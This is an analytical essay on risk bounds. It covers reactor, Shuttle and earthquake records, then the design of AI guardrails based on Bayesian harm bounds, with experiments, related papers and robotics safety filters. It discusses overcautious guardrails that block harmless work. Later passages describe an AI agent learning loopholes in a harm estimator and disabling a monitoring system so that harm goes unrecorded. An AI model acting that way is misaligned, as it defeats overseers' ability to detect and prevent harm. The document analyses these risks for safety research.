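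An accident record can hardly test a single 95% bound on one system. Even with a sound method, the true rate is above the bound for one system in 20, so finding this for one system would be strong evidence against the posterior only if the excess were very large. Bounds on many systems may also amount to little more than one test if they share an assumption, because an error in it could put most of the true rates above their bounds.

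### Reactor core melts

The first full-scale study of reactor risk appeared in 1975. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, describes how Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission ran the three-year project. Their team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Limited data made the results uncertain, but according to the history, the executive summary stated the low probabilities so confidently that it hid this uncertainty.

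The study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Its summary includes the question "How do we know that the study has included all accidents in the analysis?" In 1978, a review group concluded that the study had in general greatly understated its uncertainties.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the estimate with worldwide experience. They counted three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, which is four times the estimated rate.

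The study's 1975 figure was a median, so the mean and upper bound were higher. How much higher they were depends on the error factor, and the NRC's later risk study of five plants suggests a factor of about 3 to 10. The table applies factors of 3, 10 and one value in between to a lognormal distribution with the 1975 median.

| Error factor | Mean, one core melt per | 95% bound, one core melt per | Is the observed rate of one per 5,000 above the bound? |
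|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,000 reactor-years | 6,700 reactor-years | Yes |
| 5 | 12,400 reactor-years | 4,000 reactor-years | No |
| 10 | 7,500 reactor-years | 2,000 reactor-years | No |

The observed rate is above the mean in every row, but it is above the upper bound only if the error factor is below 4. If the review group was right that the uncertainties were too narrow, a suitably wider distribution would probably have had an upper bound above the observed rate.

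Three accidents are too few to measure the rate well. If the rate were one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number in 15,000 reactor-years would be 0.75, and the probability of three or more would be about 4%. With a flat prior, the record gives a 90% credible interval from about one in 11,000 to one in 1,900. The 1975 figure was therefore probably too low as an estimate of the worldwide rate, by a factor that could be anywhere from about two to ten.

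The worldwide rate may also be the wrong comparison. Benjamin and colleagues describe the 1975 figure as a prediction for American reactors, and only Three Mile Island was American. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that differed greatly from American plants. However, the three accidents melted five cores, because three reactors at Fukushima melted down after the same tsunami. Counting melted cores rather than accidents gives one per 3,000 reactor-years.

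The rate may also have changed. Two of the accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 2,000, so Benjamin and colleagues concluded that the risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the estimate. The factor of ten is probably too high, because ending the period just after an accident overstates the rate. The remaining 11,000 reactor-years had one accident, less than twice the estimated rate.

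Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to failures that the study left out. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, and the study's estimate of a loss of emergency cooling had not included this possibility. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover at the time. Of the three accidents, only Fukushima came from a known risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the 1975 figure.

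That agreement is weak evidence that the study was right about the risks it included. With a flat prior, one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is compatible with rates from about one in 42,000 to one in 3,200. Benjamin and colleagues also acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk. According to *NUREG-1150*, the NRC's risk study of five plants, analysts had since recognized new failures, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps, but also new ways for operators to recover before a core melts.

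### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia on the 113th, in 2003. The table lists estimates of the risk on the early flights and what each would imply about the first 25 flights. The last row comes from NASA's 2011 retrospective analysis of the whole program.

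| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| NASA retrospective (2011) | About 1 in 10 | 94% |

One loss in 25 flights is a rate 40 times the top of the Wiggins range. Although it is a single event, the excess is large enough to count against that analysis, and the loss counts far more heavily against management's figure. It barely helps to distinguish the engineers' estimate from Weatherwax's.

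The optimistic figures were adopted despite evidence of the danger. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones describes an early study that estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 40 from the record of solid-fuel boosters. NASA replaced this with an assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, on the basis of "engineering judgment". A failed seal in a solid-fuel booster later destroyed Challenger. Reporting an upper credible bound would not have helped if NASA had also chosen the probability distribution used to calculate it.

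Estimates rose after the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a contractor's study done for NASA immediately afterwards put the risk at 1 in 78. By 1998, another assessment had lowered it to 1 in 234. At that rate, the roughly 40 flights that followed had about a 16% chance of at least one loss, so the loss of Columbia was only weak evidence against the estimate.

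Hamlin, Canga and colleagues later calculated a mean risk of 1 in 85 per flight in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, with a 5th percentile of 1 in 123 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 59. An earlier version had a mean of 1 in 67 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 45. The whole program had two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is between the 2009 mean and 95th percentile.

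Hamlin and colleagues made a similar comparison after two losses in 129 flights, and thought the agreement was good. But the analysts knew about both losses when they built the model, and the 2009 figures describe a Shuttle with improvements that most of those flights lacked. The only new evidence came from the last six flights, which all returned safely. The probability of six safe returns was 93% at the 2009 mean and 90% at the upper bound, and it would have been 59% even at a loss rate of 1 in 12.

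The figure of 1 in 12 is NASA's retrospective estimate of the risk on the first flight. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the later risk model to recalculate the risk at important points in the program. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, then changed in steps as engineers redesigned parts of the vehicle, and by the 133rd mission it was about 1 in 90. It sometimes rose, as in the late 1990s, when a new way of applying foam to the fuel tank, adopted to avoid using Freon, increased debris strikes and raised the total risk by about 80%.

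The retrospective estimates may be too high. According to a newspaper account of the analysis reposted by collectSPACE, the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Those figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in 25 flights, but only one occurred. If the estimates were right, the probability of at most one loss would be about 25%, so the record is consistent with them but doesn't confirm them.

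Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to separate what analysts could have known in 1981 from what they learned from the accidents. They cut the risks of booster failure and debris strikes to the much lower values that analysts now assign to them, as if neither accident had happened. This reduced the estimate for the first flight from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42, a factor of 3.5. For the 25th flight, it reduced the estimate by a factor of about 5.

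The 95% bound in the 2009 assessment was only 1.4 times the mean. If a careful assessment in 1981 had produced an estimate of 1 in 42 with an interval of the same relative width, its upper bound would have been about 1 in 29, well below the retrospective estimate of 1 in 12. The bound would have covered uncertainty about the failure rates in the model but not the misjudged booster and debris risks.

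### Earthquake shaking

Earthquake hazard maps give forecasts for thousands of sites, so they can be tested against the record better than a forecast for one spacecraft can. *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard* (Mak and Schorlemmer, 2016) tested four editions of the US Geological Survey's national maps, published between 1996 and 2014. It used the mean hazard curve, which most users rely on despite the dispute over fractiles.

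For California, Mak and Schorlemmer had 99,885 recordings of peak acceleration from 690 stations, which had been running for 5 to 13 years each. The central and eastern United States had too few instruments, so they used 1,858 intensity readings for 2,191 postal areas from a government website where people describe the shaking they felt. In California, the two kinds of data gave similar results.

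The test counts the sites where shaking at least once exceeded the level the map forecasts for a given period, such as 100 years. Because nearby sites shake together, Mak and Schorlemmer drew 400 random subsets of sites at least 25 km apart in California and 50 km apart in the east. For each subset, they compared the count with the range that would contain it 90% of the time if the mean forecast were right.

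For peak acceleration in California, the counts broadly agreed with the mean forecast. For shaking with a period of one second, the counts were mostly lower than forecast, so the maps seem to have overstated that hazard, except at the rarest level tested. In the central and eastern states, both measures agreed with the forecast at the rarer levels. Counts were low for more common shaking only because the maps don't model very weak motion.

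Mak and Schorlemmer also checked a hazard that the maps left out, the many earthquakes that oil and gas companies had caused in the central states by injecting fluid underground. The main test excluded the affected zones. Including those zones raised the observed hazard noticeably, but the regional result still agreed with the forecast. A test over a whole region can therefore pass even when an omitted cause has made some places more dangerous.

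The agreement also has limited precision. A California subset contained about 150 stations with an average of roughly ten years of data. If the map is right, about 14 stations should have recorded shaking above their 100-year level, about four above their 400-year level, and fewer than one above the 2,475-year level that engineers use in design. Mak and Schorlemmer calculated that at the 100-year level, the test had a 90% chance of detecting a true rate at least twice the forecast. At the 400-year level, the true rate had to be about three times the forecast for the same chance of detection.

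For the site studies compared earlier, the 95% upper bound on the frequency was typically 1.9 to 3.9 times the mean. A regional test of this size would therefore often fail to distinguish a true rate at the mean from one at the upper bound. The observed rates were not clearly above the mean, so there is no sign that they exceeded an upper bound. But the test did not compare true rates with bounds at each site, so it can't show whether about 5% of such bounds are too low.

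Stronger shaking is rare, so researchers have looked for it in a larger collection of recordings. Calderon and Baker (2026), in *Observed Ground Motions That Exceeded Design Response Spectra*, examined 15,111 recordings from 1,706 stations in the western United States. They found 42 that exceeded the 2,475-year level in the 2023 national model at one or more of 105 vibration periods. Every recording that exceeded any of their four design levels came from within 50 km of the fault rupture.

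Dividing 42 by 15,111 gives about 1 in 360 per recording, where a recording is one earthquake at one station. The forecast of 1 in 2,475 is a rate per year, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Calderon and Baker did not test the forecast rates because they did not know how long each station had been operating.

If every station had operated for 30 years, about 21 would be expected to exceed the level at a single period, or about seven if they had operated for ten years. A count over 105 periods should be higher than either. Seismologists also used the observed earthquakes to help calibrate the hazard models, so the data are not independent of the forecast. The recordings show that shaking at design levels is physically realistic, which some critics had doubted, but they don't show whether the mean or an upper fractile is too low.

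### A margin for missing failures

Benjamin and colleagues proposed multiplying a calculated risk by a factor to allow for unknown and underappreciated dangers. They estimated that factor from data on several kinds of equipment by comparing early risk or failure rates with the part that known causes could explain.

| System | Early risk divided by the risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |
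| Commercial reactors in 1975 | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | About 6 |
| Space Shuttle, 25th flight | About 5 |
| Atlas rockets | About 3 |
| US Army helicopters, missiles and other systems | About 3 |
| Delta rockets | About 1 |

Delta did well because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed on five of its first ten launches. For the Shuttle and the three rocket families, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each new problem that appeared. Cross and Vesely write in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that early estimates are also optimistic because risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many faults.

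These factors are rough, since Benjamin and colleagues had to judge in hindsight which causes counted as known. For the hydro-mechanical devices and Army systems, whose risk fell by factors of up to 12 and 6, they also assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of 2. Still, most of the factors are at least as large as the ratio of the 95% bound to the mean in a typical study. Replacing a calculated mean with its upper bound would therefore often give too little margin for a new kind of system and might give more than enough for a familiar one.

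An analyst could instead widen the distribution to cover missing failures. Mak and Schorlemmer warn, however, that a modeler can make a forecast impossible to refute by including so much epistemic uncertainty that any observation falls within its range. Multiplying the mean at least leaves a definite forecast that can be tested against the observed count.

With a safety limit of 0.002, a factor of 4 would require a calculated mean no higher than 0.0005. The factor applies to risks that analysts build up from separate components and accident scenarios, as in the reactor and Shuttle studies. A record of the complete system running under realistic conditions includes failures that nobody modeled, so the 1,000 clean exposures need no such factor, provided the next exposures are like those in the record.

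## Choosing between the two numbers in an AI guardrail

A guardrail has to accept or reject each action an AI agent proposes before the agent takes it. Nobody can test an agent in every situation it might meet, so the harm rate usually can't be estimated from records of the same action. The estimate has to come from a posterior over rival theories of how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proved upper bounds on the true probability of harm and compared guardrails based on those bounds with one based on the predictive probability.

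They introduce the problem with a committee of experts. Every member's theory fits the available data equally well, and one member has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Suppose the committee has 100 members. One predicts that an action will certainly cause harm, and the other 99 predict that it will cause none. The predictive probability counts every member equally:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

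The most cautious committee member estimates the probability of harm at 100%. Since someone on the committee has the correct theory, the true probability can't be higher than the highest estimate. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would accept the action if it used the predictive probability of 1%, but reject it if it used the cautious bound of 100%.

The threshold matters too. A predictive guardrail with a threshold of 0.002, the break-even rate in the earlier example, would also reject the action.

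### How much weight the true theory keeps

If a guardrail took the maximum probability of harm over every conceivable theory, it would reject every action, because some theory will predict harm from any given action. The guardrail must drop implausible theories without dropping the true one. Posterior weights make this possible because the true theory produced the data, so its weight tends to grow.

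In the simplest case, where observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, provided its prior weight is above zero. Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's weight by its harm estimate and select the theory with the largest product. They prove that after enough data, the selected theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true probability. This is because once the true theory has the largest weight, a rival can have a larger product only if its harm estimate is higher.

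The method can fail when there is too little data, and the theorem does not specify how much is enough. Suppose the true theory has a weight of 10% and puts the probability of harm at 0.5, while a rival has a weight of 90% and puts it at 0.1. Multiplying each weight by its estimate gives 0.05 and 0.09, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate, which is a fifth of the true probability.

An agent's observations aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it did earlier. The paper's result for such data is weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, however long the agent runs. If the prior weight is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, this lower bound is 0.0005.

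The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, and the trick coin from the first section shows how it works. The coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal prior weights, so the reciprocal starts at 2. Suppose the 20% model is true. Tails has a probability of 0.8 and raises that model's weight to 0.8, for a reciprocal of 1.25. Heads has a probability of 0.2 and lowers the weight to 0.2, for a reciprocal of 5. The average after one toss is

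0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2,

the same as before the toss. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer who sold at that point would profit on average. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its starting value.

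No higher floor holds in general. For example, the true theory might give the first observation a probability of only 5% while a rival theory gives it 100%, and the two might make identical predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs and the true theory had a prior weight of 1%, its weight drops to about 0.05% and stays there, since no later evidence distinguishes it from the rival.

The 1 − δ in this result is the share of possible histories, under the true theory, in which the floor holds, so it is closer to a classical confidence level than to a credibility level.

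### From weights to bounds

The predictive probability by itself limits the true probability of harm. Write w for a theory's posterior weight and h for its harm estimate, with w\* and h\* for the true theory. The predictive probability is the sum of w × h over all theories. The true theory contributes one term to that sum and no term is negative, so

w\* × h\* ≤ predictive probability, and therefore h\* ≤ predictive probability / w\*.

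In the committee example, the limit is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is the actual probability of harm if the alarmed member's theory is correct. This limit resembles the one Markov's inequality puts on a credible bound, except that it divides by the true theory's weight instead of the tail probability.

An operator who is confident that the true theory has a weight of at least 1% can keep the true probability of harm at or below 0.1 by rejecting every action with a predictive probability above 0.001. This rule rejects everything that a maximum over all theories with at least 1% weight would reject at a threshold of 0.1, because any such theory with an estimate above 0.1 pushes the predictive probability above 0.001. It also rejects some actions that the maximum would allow, such as one to which every theory assigns a 0.005 probability of harm.

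The paper's first bound for dependent data uses the same algebra. It replaces the sum with its largest single term and the unknown weight w\* with the floor, giving

h\* ≤ (largest value of w × h) / (δ × prior weight of the true theory).

With δ at 0.05, the committee's bound is 0.01/0.0005 = 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and prefer a second bound that avoids the division.

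The second bound ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is plausible at every step. In that case, the highest harm estimate among the plausible theories is an upper bound on the true probability of harm for every action at every step. The table gives an example with four theories.

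| Theory, ranked by weight | Posterior weight | Share of combined weight | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The predictive probability of harm is about 0.03. With α at 0.1, only the first two theories are plausible, and the highest probability of harm among them is 0.01, which is lower than the predictive probability. This maximum rises to 0.2 with α at 0.05 and to 0.9 with α at 0.005.

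All 100 committee members have equal weight, so the member ranked tenth has a tenth of the combined weight of the members up to and including its rank, and the member ranked hundredth has a hundredth. With α at 0.05, only the first 20 members count as plausible, and the guardrail's method of breaking ties determines whether they include the member that predicts harm. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0005, which keeps all 100 members and makes the bound 1.

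### How the maximum differs from a credible bound

To compute a 95% credible bound, one ranks the theories by their harm estimates and ignores the top 5% of the probability, however many theories share it. The maximum instead depends on each theory's individual weight. The committee's 95% credible bound is zero because theories that predict no harm have 99% of the probability.

The opposite can happen when many low-weight theories agree. Suppose one theory has a weight of 50% and predicts no harm, while 1,000 theories with a weight of 0.05% each put the probability of harm at 0.5. The predictive probability is 0.25 and the 95% credible bound is 0.5. But with α at 0.01, only the leading theory is plausible, so the maximum harm probability among plausible theories is zero. Merging the 1,000 theories into one would raise that maximum to 0.5 without changing the predictive probability or the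 credible bound.

The system with 1,000 clean exposures shows the same sensitivity. The theorem applies to a list of theories, so each harm rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.0001, counts as one theory, and all have equal prior weight. With α at 0.01, the highest plausible rate is 0.0023. With steps of 0.00001, it falls to 0.0007, which is below the predictive probability of about 0.0010.

Neither of those maximums has a guarantee, because α is larger than the prior weight of any single rate. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.000005 for the coarse list and 0.0000005 for the fine one. The bound is then about 0.0098 in both cases, more than three times the 95% credible bound of 0.0030. The 95% guarantee holds whichever listed rate is true and at every moment of operation, whereas a credible bound has its stated probability only on average over the prior.

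### The exploding bandit

In machine learning, a bandit is a set of slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Bengio and colleagues built one with 10 arms and let an agent pull up to 25 times per episode. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features. The agent can see which features each arm has, but not which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

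Each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts by giving the theories equal weights and updates them after every reward. It picks arms at random but favors those with higher expected rewards.

If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. An arm whose average reward equals that level explodes on half its pulls. The researchers set the level at the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They did this to imitate cases where what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

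The experiment ran each guardrail for 10,000 episodes at several rejection thresholds. The first guardrail "cheats" by using the true theory. The second uses the predictive probability of harm. The third uses the highest harm probability among plausible theories, with different values of α. The fourth uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, a method that assumes independent data, although the data here are not independent. An episode ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

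| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the predictive probability at higher thresholds |
| Predictive probability | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory at higher thresholds |
| Maximum, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
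| Maximum, middling α | Close to the predictive guardrail, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Close to the predictive guardrail, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
| Maximum, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects anything | Rises with the extra risk, then starts to fall at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Largest product | Few | Low, much as with α near 0 |

At intermediate values of α, the maximum had no consistent advantage over the predictive probability, and sometimes it had both more deaths and less reward. The theorem is also hard to use here because each theory has a prior weight of only 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee therefore requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is near the low end of the range, where the guardrail rejects almost every action. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing.

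The cheating guardrail's harm estimates are exact, so the deaths under it come from the threshold. If each of 25 actions has a 0.1 probability of harm, the episode has about a 93% chance of ending in an explosion, as the paper notes. To keep that chance below 5%, each action's probability of harm could be at most about 0.002.

The researchers also measured how often the maximum was at least as high as the true probability when the agent picked arms uniformly at random, with no rejections or deaths. For larger values of α, the maximum overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires, but the overestimates came from safer arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

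A likely reason is that few theories predict rewards as high as those of the most dangerous arms. A guardrail that follows only the one or two leading theories therefore tends to rate these arms as ordinary. Even a guardrail that usually overestimates harm may then miss the most dangerous actions, where it matters most.

This setting favored both kinds of guardrail because the agent could compute the posterior exactly and the true theory was always on its list with a known prior weight. An agent outside a simulation has none of these advantages.

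### If the true theory is missing

Every bound in the paper requires the true theory to have some prior weight. Suppose an analyst is sure that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, but it is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% model by four, and each tail divides them by four. When there have been five more heads than tails, the analyst is 99.9% sure of the 80% model. With enough tosses, the analyst will at some point be just as sure of the 20% model, and the posterior will keep swinging between the two. Bengio and colleagues give a general version of this example.

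Both numbers have this problem. If heads counts as a harm, the analyst's predictive probability swings between about 0.2 and 0.8. With a moderate α, the maximum does too, so neither number is reliably near 0.5.

Even when the true theory is on the list, nobody knows its prior weight, so an operator can't be sure that α is small enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which presents the "Scientist AI" proposal behind much of this work, proposes favoring theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, a true theory that takes 100 digits to state has a prior weight of about 10^−30. A 95% guarantee would need an α about 20 times smaller than that. The guardrail would have to check an enormous number of theories, including many that predict harm from ordinary actions.

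According to the same work, ignoring rival theories leads to wrong and overconfident predictions, which increases the risk of harm. This is a reason to keep many theories, and it supports averaging over them at least as much as it supports taking a maximum.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note about the paper, argues that the guarantee is circular. To confirm that the list contains the true theory, an engineer would have to check that the system models the world well enough, which is the safety question the bound was supposed to answer. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under a rule against text written with language models, so its standing is weak, but its argument can still be judged on its merits.

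The note's criticism of the guarantee is correct. It doesn't show that the guardrail is useless, because operators could still compare the guardrail's estimates with what happens, as seismologists do with hazard maps. The note also claims that the bound has no fallback when the true theory is missing, which is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the posterior concentrates on whichever listed theories are closest to the truth. This fallback is limited, though, because a theory that predicts the observations almost perfectly could still be wrong about harm.

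Another objection in the note is that the proofs cover only a countable list of theories. Any computer is limited to such a list anyway, so the objection matters only if the true theory is not on it. Bengio and colleagues state that their proofs require the true theory to be on the list. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the evidence, much as people imagine particular ways a plan could go wrong.

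### A guarantee relative to the posterior

LawZero, a research organization that Bengio founded, has since developed a guardrail that uses a predictive probability. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a predictor estimates how likely a harm would be if the system released an answer and how likely it would be if the system released none. The system withholds the answer if the log-odds of the first probability exceed those of the second by more than a set amount, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

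Raising the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01 increases its log-odds by about 2.3, as does raising it from one in a million to one in 100,000. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.35 increases the log-odds by about 0.8. A guardrail that blocks increases above 1 would block the first two and allow the third, even though the third adds far more to the probability of harm. Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to small increases in the probability of very rare catastrophes, but they fit an expected-loss calculation poorly when the risk is already high without an answer.

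The main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that would lead to serious harm even behind the guardrail. The bound is the largest share of such predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both quantities are small because causing serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not reward this.

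That promise concerns harm as the Bayesian posterior estimates it, whereas the earlier paper tried to bound harm under the true theory. In the committee example, the posterior gives a 1% probability of harm to an action that the alarmed member considers certain to cause it. Even if that member is right, a predictor that reports the posterior's 1% has met LawZero's standard. The paper states that it does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to too little data, and it treats whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers as a separate question. The theorem therefore does not require the true theory to be on the list, but it gives no protection to an operator who worries that the alarmed member is right.

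### Errors that an agent can find

A guardrail has to estimate the posterior with a trained neural network, because exact calculation is infeasible for any realistic set of theories. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, is optimistic that more computing power will bring such estimates closer to the true posterior, so that safety would improve as AI systems gain resources. He also lists an open problem, which is that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator.

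An average error rate understates this danger. If an estimator wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 harmful actions will probably get at least one through. An agent that learns which proposals succeed will get them through more often.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the predictor fails on a question if it reports a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, where ρ is a chosen tolerance. It also fails if it reports a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.01, the predictor would fail by reporting less than 0.5% for a harm with a posterior probability above 1%. If the predictor converges to the posterior as training continues, the share of questions on which it fails falls to zero. That share is measured over the questions the system normally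 receives, but an agent searching for loopholes would ask unusual ones. The paper leaves adversarial questions for later work.

The maximum over plausible theories is harder to estimate than the predictive probability because, as Bengio and colleagues note, finding the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior. If the search misses the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm, the "upper bound" may be too low, and a user could not tell from the output. Random errors in the estimates can also make the bound too high, because the maximum tends to pick overestimates.

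Using the maximum probability of harm across theories helps against one form of cheating. Suppose one theory defines harm as what actually happens and another defines it as what the monitoring system records. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If an agent considers disabling the monitor, the action is harmful under the first theory but harmless under the second, because no harm would appear in the records. The maximum uses the first theory's higher probability.

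If the first theory has a weight of 1%, the predictive probability of harm is about 1%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 allows the tampering. If α is small enough to keep both theories, the maximum probability of harm across them is close to 1, and the guardrail blocks the tampering. The guardrail needs to block the first attempt, because if it fails, the false record will count as evidence for the wrong theory.

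### Caution that blocks its own correction

A theory can fit all the data and still be wrong about an action the agent has never taken. If the guardrail rejects that action, the agent never collects the evidence that would refute the theory. Suppose an action is harmless, but a theory with a weight of 1% implies that it is certain to cause harm. A predictive guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 lets the agent take the action once, and the harmless result eliminates the theory. A guardrail that uses the maximum harm probability across theories may reject the action forever.

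Bengio and colleagues list bounding this overcaution as their first open problem. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior, which would supply the missing evidence without letting the agent experiment.

Robotics researchers already face this problem with safety filters, which override a robot's planner when the robot is about to enter a dangerous state. One filter, UNISafe, treats any situation too unlike its training data as dangerous. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that this can keep a robot out of places that are unfamiliar but safe. The paper's own filter starts with a safety estimate that ignores uncertainty, then adjusts its threshold for intervening based on the prediction errors it observes.

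*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead keeps a worst-case rule and updates the range of cases it covers. Its filter estimates during operation how wrong the robot's learned model of its surroundings might be, and assumes the worst error within that range. The filter was safer than existing methods in simulation and on real hardware, but it has no formal guarantee. Its supporting theorem assumes that the robot's runs resemble those used for calibration, and the filter's own interventions can break that assumption.

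Better information can also reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) studies a vehicle near a pedestrian whose intentions it has to infer. A filter that used only the physical state kept the vehicle safe in 77.7% of runs and let it complete its task in 37.6%. A filter that also tracked the vehicle's beliefs about the pedestrian improved both results. An earlier guarantee for that kind of filter held only if the pedestrian's behavior always stayed within the range the vehicle inferred, much as Bengio and colleagues need the true theory to be in the plausible set. The new method gives a probabilistic guarantee without that condition.

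Some overcaution may be unavoidable in guardrails on language models. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether a given output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof does not show how often a guard would block permitted outputs in practice, and many policies can be enforced exactly.

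*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) offers a way to measure the problem. The filters it studies use a compressed description of each situation. The paper divides these descriptions into cells, and the filter makes one decision per cell. If a safe move and an unsafe one fall into the same cell, the filter has to accept both or refuse both. If 80 of 1,000 recorded safe moves share a cell with a recorded unsafe move, a filter that refuses every recorded unsafe move must also refuse at least 8% of the safe ones. Switching from an upper bound to a mean can't lower that minimum, because the description doesn't distinguish between the moves.

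Of three designs compared at the same level of caution, the one with a separate description trained for safety had the least overlap. It refused fewer safe moves and let the robot reach more of its goals. In a test with a movable block, it prevented most collisions, and the robot reached as many goals as it did without a filter. However, the robot ended more runs by hitting a wall than it did with the other filters.
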